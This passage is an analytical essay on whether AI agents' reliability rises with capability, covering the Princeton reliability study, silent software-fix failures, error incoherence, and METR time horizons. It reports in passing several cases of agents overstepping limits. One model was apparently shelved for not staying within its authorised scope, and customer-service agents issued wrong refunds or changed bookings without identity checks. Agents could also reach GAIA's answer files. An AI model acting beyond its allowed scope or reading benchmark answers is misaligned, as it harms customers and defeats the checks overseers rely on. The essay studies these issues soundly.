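Models no longer show several of the failures that people once cited as evidence that they lacked an ability. Kannegieter wrote in August 2024 that language models can't reason, citing as part of the evidence that the best score on the ARC puzzles was 43%, while people averaged 84%. Within months, a model passed the target for those puzzles. That is hard to explain if models can only repeat patterns from their training, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are harder still.

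Marcus's record is mixed. In March 2022 he published an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which LeCun and others publicly mocked. As a forecast about progress in general, the title was wrong. People still dispute the article's narrower claim, that better word prediction wouldn't bring genuine comprehension, because they have no agreed test for comprehension. In February 2025 Marcus doubted that test-time compute, which gives a model extra time to reason before it answers, would do much outside mathematics and programming. The gains have since reached puzzle games, though these, like mathematics and programming, have a clear measure of success. He told investors to expect "a major correction, possibly soon", which hasn't come as of October 2026. He was more accurate about hallucination, which was still common in GPT-5 six months after he wrote.

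LeCun and Browning's prediction of "never" is hard to judge because the leading models now learn from images and from trial and error as well as from language.

Anyone who holds this view should say in advance which failure will persist. A reasonable test would use new tasks, each given in several wordings and with irrelevant details added. If models of the current general design lost no more accuracy from those changes than people do, and this remained true as the tasks changed, it would be hard to maintain that the models lacked robust abstraction. If they improved on every published test but kept making mistakes on the new tasks, Mitchell's explanation would look much more plausible.

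### Correction by other people

An accountant is dependable partly because of the people around her. If she makes a mistake, a colleague, a client or the tax office may tell her, and she will probably remember it next year. The people she works with also learn what she tends to get wrong and look out for it. Social skill may develop in a similar way. A friend who brings you a hot coffee may learn that you prefer iced and bring that next time. A language model often begins a conversation with no memory of the last one, unless the software around it supplies notes, and it doesn't lose a job or a friend over a mistake. The Yale Review article lists "a profound caring about the consequences of our actions" among the things people have and language models lack.

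The part of this view that concerns people is old. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and a theorist of organisations, held that individuals can take in and work out only so much, and that organisations make up for some of these limits. He still badly overestimated how quickly machines would improve. Mitchell recalls that in 1965 he predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man can do.

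Karpathy comes closer to applying the idea to AI. He told Patel that developers were still mostly working with single agents, and that nobody had convincingly given models a culture or organisations of their own. He expects this to change, but he attributed the delay to the weakness of the models, which he compared to gifted children with perfect memories who don't really know what they're doing. On the social view, the lack of culture would explain part of that weakness.

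Mitchell also describes scholars who think of language models as social technologies, like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which give people access to what others have learned and help them coordinate. Their claim is about what AI is and how it will change society, so it doesn't support the social view. It doesn't imply that a model would become dependable if it had colleagues, and if a model is more like a library than a person, it isn't clear what having colleagues would mean.

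So nobody named here holds the complete view, and it faces an obvious objection. A temporary doctor can be competent on her first morning at a hospital where she knows no one. A defender would answer that she brings decades of correction from teachers, patients and former colleagues. That seems right to me, but it weakens the claim, because a model might get the equivalent from training and wouldn't need lasting relationships of its own. Karpathy's description of learning Korean also weakens the claim. His tutor worked out what he knew and didn't know by asking well-chosen questions in a very short conversation. He thought no model came close to doing this, but it required skill and hardly any shared history.

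An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same model the same stream of work for several months in two arrangements. In one, it would start fresh each day, and in the other, it would keep a record of corrections from the people it works with. If the view is right, the difference between the two in both errors and misunderstandings should grow over time. If the two did equally well, or if the model that starts fresh matched an experienced human colleague, that would be strong evidence against the view. The colleagues would need to be different enough to notice each other's mistakes, which several copies of one model might not be.

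### Where the views agree

All three views treat test scores as a poor guide to whether a system can do a job. Mitchell quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that tasks which are easy to measure tend not to resemble complicated professional work. She and Karpathy both use the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them. Karpathy told Patel that computers got very good at recognising things in images, but that the job also involves patients and a good deal of other messy work.

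The remedies overlap too. Rossi proposes a logic checker, an extra component in an engineered system, because she thinks the model lacks something. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a culture of reporting incidents when agents fail, which can help an institution learn from mistakes. Karpathy expects AI to handle perhaps 80% of call-centre volume while people take the rest and supervise small teams of AIs. He also suspects that driverless taxis depend on staff in remote control rooms more than passengers realise.

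How long people will need such checks depends on which view is right. If a missing ability causes the errors, a new kind of model could make many of the checks unnecessary. An engineer would probably expect the checks to stay, as they did in aviation even after aircraft became very safe. They would also stay on the social view, since even experienced professionals have colleagues who read their work.

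## Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability rises with capability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. More accurate models had higher reliability scores overall. But they weren't much more likely to get the same result twice, and on one of the two tests they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

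### How the Princeton study worked

The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The questions involve web searches, files and code, and take from one or two steps for the easiest to six or more for the hardest. People usually get over 90% of them right. The second set came from τ-bench, the customer service test, and involved airline bookings, refunds and cancellations. It had 26 tasks because another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50.

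Each agent attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random choice among likely next words in models that allowed it. Results still varied, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. The researchers point out that turning off the random choice may make agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

The researchers then made conditions harder by giving the agents five rewordings of each instruction, making tools fail with a 20% probability, and changing details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to check records of the runs for rule violations and rate how serious they were.

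Their final paper, for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, replaces the figures in a February preprint. The preprint's formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Four readers noticed the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, which were in a file on the same system and on public websites. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes both corrections and gives the revised scores.

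### What the scores measure

Outcome consistency is the score for getting the same result again. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

A success rate of 0.5 scores 0, a rate of 0.9 scores 0.64, and a rate of 1 scores 1. The researchers calculate the score for each task and average the results. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a rate of 0.1 also scores 0.64, and an agent that never succeeds scores 1. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fails in the same way as "perfectly consistent and entirely unreliable".

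The steady system from the first section would score 1. The erratic system should score 0, but with only five runs per task it would average about 0.2, because five attempts with an even chance of success often split four to one and occasionally all have the same result. The published scores are therefore slightly too high for erratic agents.

The wider consistency dimension also includes the actions an agent takes, their order, and how much computing time and money it uses. These matter to a company that has to audit or budget for an agent, but an agent can reach the same good answer in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, across six models and 19 tasks, agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered, and that this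 variation had no clear effect on success. The findings may differ because GAIA leaves an agent more ways to proceed.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy in harder conditions divided by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75 for prompt robustness.

Predictability covers calibration and discrimination, which the researchers combine using the Brier score. They average the squared difference between confidence and result over all tasks, then subtract that average from 1. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it gets the task right and 0.81 when it gets it wrong. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

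The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety has its own score, based on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violation could do. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still have a high average.

### What improved with accuracy

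Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models they tested, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Their scores also support a more optimistic reading. On Princeton's tracker, which averages the two tests, overall reliability and accuracy correlate at about 0.92 across the 15 agents (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none). Reliability also had less room to rise, because the least accurate agent got 17% of tasks right but already had a reliability score of 0.69. Compared with that agent, the most reliable one had a shortfall from perfect accuracy that was about 70% smaller and a shortfall from perfect reliability that was 58% smaller, so reliability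 still lags, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

However, part of the correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have a Brier score and a calibration score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, both scores would rise by the same amount, even though its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures. Of the components of the overall score, the Brier score correlates most strongly with accuracy, at about 0.93. The correlation for outcome consistency is about 0.43, which could be chance with so few agents.

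The scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA show how the parts differ. Here are five of the 15 agents, listed by accuracy. The agent with 62.8% is GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for it.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
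| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Calibration has clearly improved, and not just because agents fail less often. The agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.97 for calibration, but would have scored only about 0.69 if it had always claimed to be certain. Anthropic's Claude models were especially well calibrated. On τ-bench, though, nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident.

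Discrimination didn't improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate agent had the lowest score of all 15, at 0.57. If a company let this agent handle the half of its cases the agent was most confident about and sent the rest to staff, many of the failures would be in the half that nobody checks. Newer agents did somewhat better on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer's replies give an agent clues that something has gone wrong.

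Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low for every model. That description fits GPT-5.5, whose consistency score on GAIA was 0.60, meaning that two of its attempts at the same question had different results about a quarter of the time. It fits the four most accurate agents less well, since they scored 0.83 or 0.84 and two of their attempts differed about a tenth of the time. That might be good enough for research that someone will read through, but hardly for issuing refunds.

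The agent with 12.9% accuracy also scored 0.84, mostly because it failed repeatedly. Accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency, which an agent reaches when it is equally likely to succeed at every task. The minimum is 0.34 for the agent with 79.2% accuracy, which scored 0.84, and 0.24 for the agent with 25.7% accuracy, which scored 0.82. Both scores are about three quarters of the way from the minimum to a perfect score, so by this measure the first agent was no more consistent than the second, despite being three times as accurate.

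In the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a problem in more ways. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and some small models may be consistent only because they fail every time. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

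Obedience to rules did improve with capability. On the tracker, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for one of the most accurate. Nearly all the difference comes from customer service, because every agent avoided violations on at least 98% of GAIA tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. A language model judged whether rules were broken, and its judgments may contain mistakes. More capable models also won't necessarily keep improving at following rules. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

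Agents also handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to wording. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. An agent that misreads a reworded question may start with the wrong web search and get further from the answer with every step. In τ-bench, each request allows only a few sensible actions, so a small misreading has less effect.

All these results depend on two tests, each run with one harness. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the tracker doesn't yet show whether GPT-6 Astra or other models released since September have changed the pattern. The data company Toloka, which has a commercial interest in such tests, ran 18 models five times each on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of the tasks on all five runs, according to Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*.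 That study doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do either.

### When agents repeat the same mistake

Consistency is useful to a company partly because disagreement between runs can signal a doubtful answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) offers some support for this. Agents were 82% to 87% accurate on tasks where they took nearly the same actions each time, compared with 41% to 65% on tasks where their actions varied a lot. But agents tend to be both consistent and successful on easy tasks. Among easy tasks alone, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent tasks shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 6.8 for GPT-5 and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models overall.

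An agent can also fail at the same task every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every attempt, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five fixes failed. Someone who checked only whether the agent finished, or whether it behaved similarly each time, would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Mehta calls these silent semantic failures, because nothing crashes and the code looks reasonable but does the wrong thing.

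| Model | Attempts with a fix submitted | Attempts that passed the tests | Bugs with five submissions and no pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

For most bugs, a model either passed on all five attempts or failed on all five. These models were therefore closer to the steady system than to the erratic one, and a company could not have found most of their failures by rerunning them and comparing the results. Gemini was safer than GPT-5 in one respect, because it sometimes submitted nothing when it had no fix.

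Mehta thinks the model misreads the bug report in the same way each time. His evidence is that GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug had an average text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes for different bugs. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because any two attempts at the same bug will probably change the same part of the program, and GPT-5's fixes for the same bug, right or wrong, averaged 0.29 on what seems to be a comparable measure. Better evidence is that different models failed on the same bugs. Seven bugs were silent failures for at least three of the four models, and eight bugs were never fixed by any model. Some of those eight may have faulty tests, as many of the τ-bench tasks did, but others probably have descriptions that point to the wrong cause.

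Asking for more care beforehand didn't help much. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when Mehta told it to state its understanding of the bug before changing any code, and to 44.0% when he told it to write a failing test first. In another experiment, he fixed the bug in advance but still gave the agent the old report. All four models should have noticed that there was nothing left to do, but they changed the correct code on 60% to 90% of attempts, and a more consistent version of such an agent would make the same unnecessary change every time.

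### Whether errors become more random

If many failures are systematic, it matters whether that will still be true of larger models and harder tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. It defines error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The researchers studied this for safety reasons, since a model with a harmful goal might cause trouble in a consistent direction, while an incoherent model's failures would be more like industrial accidents.

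The calculation is simplest for a software test that a model passes with probability *p*. Counting a pass as 0 and a failure as 1, the average error is 1 − p, which has two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (1 − *p*)² is the systematic part of the error and *p*(1 − *p*) is the random part. The random part divided by the total is *p*. If the model passes a test 90% of the time, then 90% of its error is random, so it would pass on a second attempt after nine out of ten failures.

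The random share can therefore rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the random share goes from 50% to 90%, but the random error itself falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Retrying would also fix most of the remaining failures.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science and general knowledge exams, software bugs and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples for most questions, and used a related formula based on probabilities for multiple-choice exams. On every kind of task, errors were more random where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was random.

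The results on model size are less clear. In Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of errors fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues say this trend is noisy. They conclude that scale alone probably won't eliminate incoherence. That seems reasonable for the models they tested, but those models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Also, even when the random share rises, the number of random errors can fall, because larger models make fewer errors overall.

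Run length may explain why these results seem to conflict with Mehta's finding that agents repeat their mistakes. He found that silent failures were somewhat more common in shorter runs (a correlation of −0.26), as one would expect if the agent settled on a wrong reading of the task early and submitted its fix. Longer runs give repeated attempts more chances to diverge. If this is right, repeating a task and comparing the answers will catch more errors in long, difficult work than in short tasks that the agent has misunderstood from the start.

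### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always gets everything right wouldn't need a separate reliability score, but they call this objection to the Princeton approach "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests. A perfect model would have an outcome consistency of 1, because it would succeed on every run, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence.

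The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because consistency becomes redundant well before accuracy is perfect. An agent with 95% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and the minimum rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy and above 0.99 at 99.9%. If an agent is that accurate on a company's own work, the company learns almost nothing more from the consistency score. At around 80% accuracy, which is about what the best agents in the study achieved, the minimum is only 0.36, so the company can still learn a lot from the score.

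The appeal to harder tests is also only partly convincing. It explains why the newest models will often look unreliable on the newest tests, but a company that needs the same refunds processed next year doesn't care how the agent does on harder work. The optimists' prediction was about fixed tasks, and on those, better models may well make reliability a smaller problem. The growth of METR's 80% time horizons is a sign that this is happening. On the Princeton tests, which are also fixed, the most accurate agents did have fairly high consistency, although GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the model it replaced but no more reliable.

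Other parts of reliability don't follow from a perfect test score. An agent could answer every GAIA question correctly as written and still fail when someone rewords it. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes a booking correctly without checking who is calling. The agent passes τ-bench, which compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. The caller may well have been the right customer, but a stranger who guessed a booking number could have made the same change. A test could count the missed check as a failure and include every likely rewording. Perfect accuracy on such a test would make a separate reliability score unnecessary because the test would already have measured reliability.

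## Do small errors add up to failure on long tasks?

Many of GAIA's questions take only a few steps, but an agent that spends an afternoon on a software project may take hundreds, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. LeCun bases his argument about accumulating errors on this fact. His arithmetic is simple and correct, but it depends on two assumptions about how agents fail. Optimists also use the same arithmetic in one of their better arguments.

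### The compounding argument

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

LeCun applied this to language models in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one word or part of a word at a time, using everything it has written so far as input. If each word has a small chance of introducing an error that the model can't correct, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

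Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions and reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They ask how many steps *H* an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to some level *s*. Solving *p*^*H* = *s* gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so dividing the error rate by ten makes the longest manageable task about ten times longer.

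| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point, so people may conclude that progress has stalled even as much longer tasks come within reach. Karpathy's march of nines also seems less discouraging when each additional nine multiplies the length of task a system can manage by ten.

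The assumption that mistakes are final is easier to challenge. An agent that runs its program, sees an error message and corrects the line can still complete its task. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% without repairs to 90% with them.

Agents have been getting better at correcting their own mistakes for some time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with failed runs by a newer one. Newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the old one tended to repeat the action that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, and an agent can't take back a message it has already sent. A harness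 can add checks, for example by having several copies of a model vote on each step. Models have completed a task of a million steps this way.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The other assumption is that the risk of error stays the same from the first step to the last. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means that the model failed to carry out a procedure it already had.

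All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn, so the models were getting worse as the task went on.

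Two possible causes were the growing length of the input and the models' own earlier mistakes, which remained in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect record, smaller models still did somewhat worse than at the start, so length mattered. Models also did worse the more errors the record contained, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the likeliest way, so wrong answers in the record may well make further wrong answers more likely.

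Making models larger helped with the first problem but didn't solve the second. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but still became less accurate when it contained errors. Training models to reason before answering prevented this decline. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern. The models may also have approached each turn afresh because they could no longer see their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns from the input also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

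Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one answer at 80% accuracy or better. Large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get past six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

These models are more than a year old, and adding numbers is very different from running a project. The scoring also gave models no credit for correcting earlier mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues report finding self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA, so it isn't limited to addition.

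Later steps can also be harder simply because the model has more to remember. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates three things that a model has to do over hundreds of steps: recognise items it has seen before, process the current one, and keep a count. Mistakes in recognising repeats became more common as the run went on, while the model made no counting errors. The extra mistakes came from missing items last seen long ago and from false alarms on new ones. When the gap since an item last appeared was the same, the model did about as well late in the run as early on.

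Attempts to help the model sometimes backfired. Listing the items already seen reduced its mistakes somewhat, but when the rules were repeated before every step, it began making recognition errors within 25 steps on every run. The model also began to miscount, which it had not done before, when a block of irrelevant text preceded each step. The experiments on model size used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, so leading systems may be less fragile. Still, a developer who adds reminders to a harness should test whether they help.

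### Ord's half-life

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, got around this by using the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and its 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

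S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀).

This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete two days' work just by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. Once T₅₀ has been measured, the horizon for any other success rate *p* can be calculated as T₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 5 hours |
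| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 26 seconds |

When Ord wrote, METR's horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another two years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later reanalysis, gives a doubling time of about four months, which would shorten the four years to about two.

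Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He argued that the data gave little reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant failure rate, though he didn't claim the rate was exactly constant. People were an exception, because their success rate fell more slowly on long tasks. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord noted that the same pattern could come from mixing people of different ability.

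### Why the 80% horizons fall short

If the failure rate is constant, the ratio between the two horizons should be 0.32. METR has published estimates for three of Anthropic's models that can be used to check this.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

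Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half for Opus 4.5 and at least five hours for Mythos Preview. Both did worse on short tasks than it would predict from their performance on long ones.

A natural explanation is that agents are most likely to go wrong near the start. If an agent misreads a bug report in the first few minutes, it will fail even if the task is short, but if it reads the report correctly, the rest may go fairly smoothly. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate falls if a parameter called κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

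This persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that his old model was too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figures, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon.

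But the same ratios can appear even if the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 20 minutes on the half that don't. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 87 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.16, which is about half of what Ord's formula gives. The tasks that don't suit the agent cause most of the early failures, and long before the 50% mark, nearly all its successes come from the tasks that do.

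Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length can't rule it out, however precise the data. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when the same model attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered. METR's agents therefore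 also have a good deal in common with the steady system from the first section.

Zhao uses these repeated attempts to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the two successes should be harder, because they require getting through the riskier first hour twice. For the leading models, two successes were typically only as hard as one task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

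That is evidence against Hamilton's reading, but it isn't conclusive. The result held for all five leading models in METR's older data when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer data it held for three of the five he could test this way, and for none of ten when he kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that long tasks vary as much in difficulty as short ones. The risk might not rise within a task at all, because a task that takes a person twice as long could be more than twice as hard for a model. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

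For now, differences between tasks seem to explain the short 80% horizons better than the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If this is right, a company needs to know which tasks suit an agent before it starts, whereas if the risk fell over time, the company could relax once the agent had got past the first few minutes.

### The curve behind the numbers

Part of the mismatch may come from METR's statistics. To get a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results on all tasks:

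success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). It is calculated from *h* and β rather than measured separately, so anything that flattens the curve shortens the 80% horizon.

A few failures on very easy tasks can shift estimates of how well a model handles hard tasks, in both directions. In a March research note, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

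Until March 2026, METR's calculation also mistakenly included a term that made all the curves too flat, which lowered 80% horizons and raised 50% horizons for strong models. The figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction, so its ratio of 0.09 is probably too low. Errors in the human times also lower the ratio. When METR had to estimate how long a task takes, about a fifth of its estimates were off by more than a factor of four.

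The horizons are rough estimates. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. For Mythos Preview, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours.

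These problems are worse at the success rates that matter for unattended work. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's. METR says it can't estimate 99% horizons with its present tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would appear never to reach 99%.

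### Fast growth on METR's tasks, less in real research

Whatever their exact values, the 80% horizons have grown quickly. They rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original paper of March 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview in May 2026. That is about a twelvefold increase in 14 months, or a doubling roughly every four months. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in between, and the correction in March raised the later figure, but neither seems likely to explain most of the rise. Up to early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days, as one would expect if failures were becoming rarer on both easy and hard tasks.

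Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent gains are in the harder range, which makes them more impressive. But the series may be near its end, since Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026.

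Evidence from OpenAI's own research is less encouraging. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat in 2026. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

Small errors are much less likely to add up to failure if a person repairs them along the way. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of four hours, working alone, completes an eight-hour task 25% of the time. If someone checks the work at the halfway point and fixes any mistakes, only the second half can still fail, and the success rate rises to 50%. Half of those successes depend on the person's help. Counting these assisted successes would make agents look able to work alone for much longer than they can.

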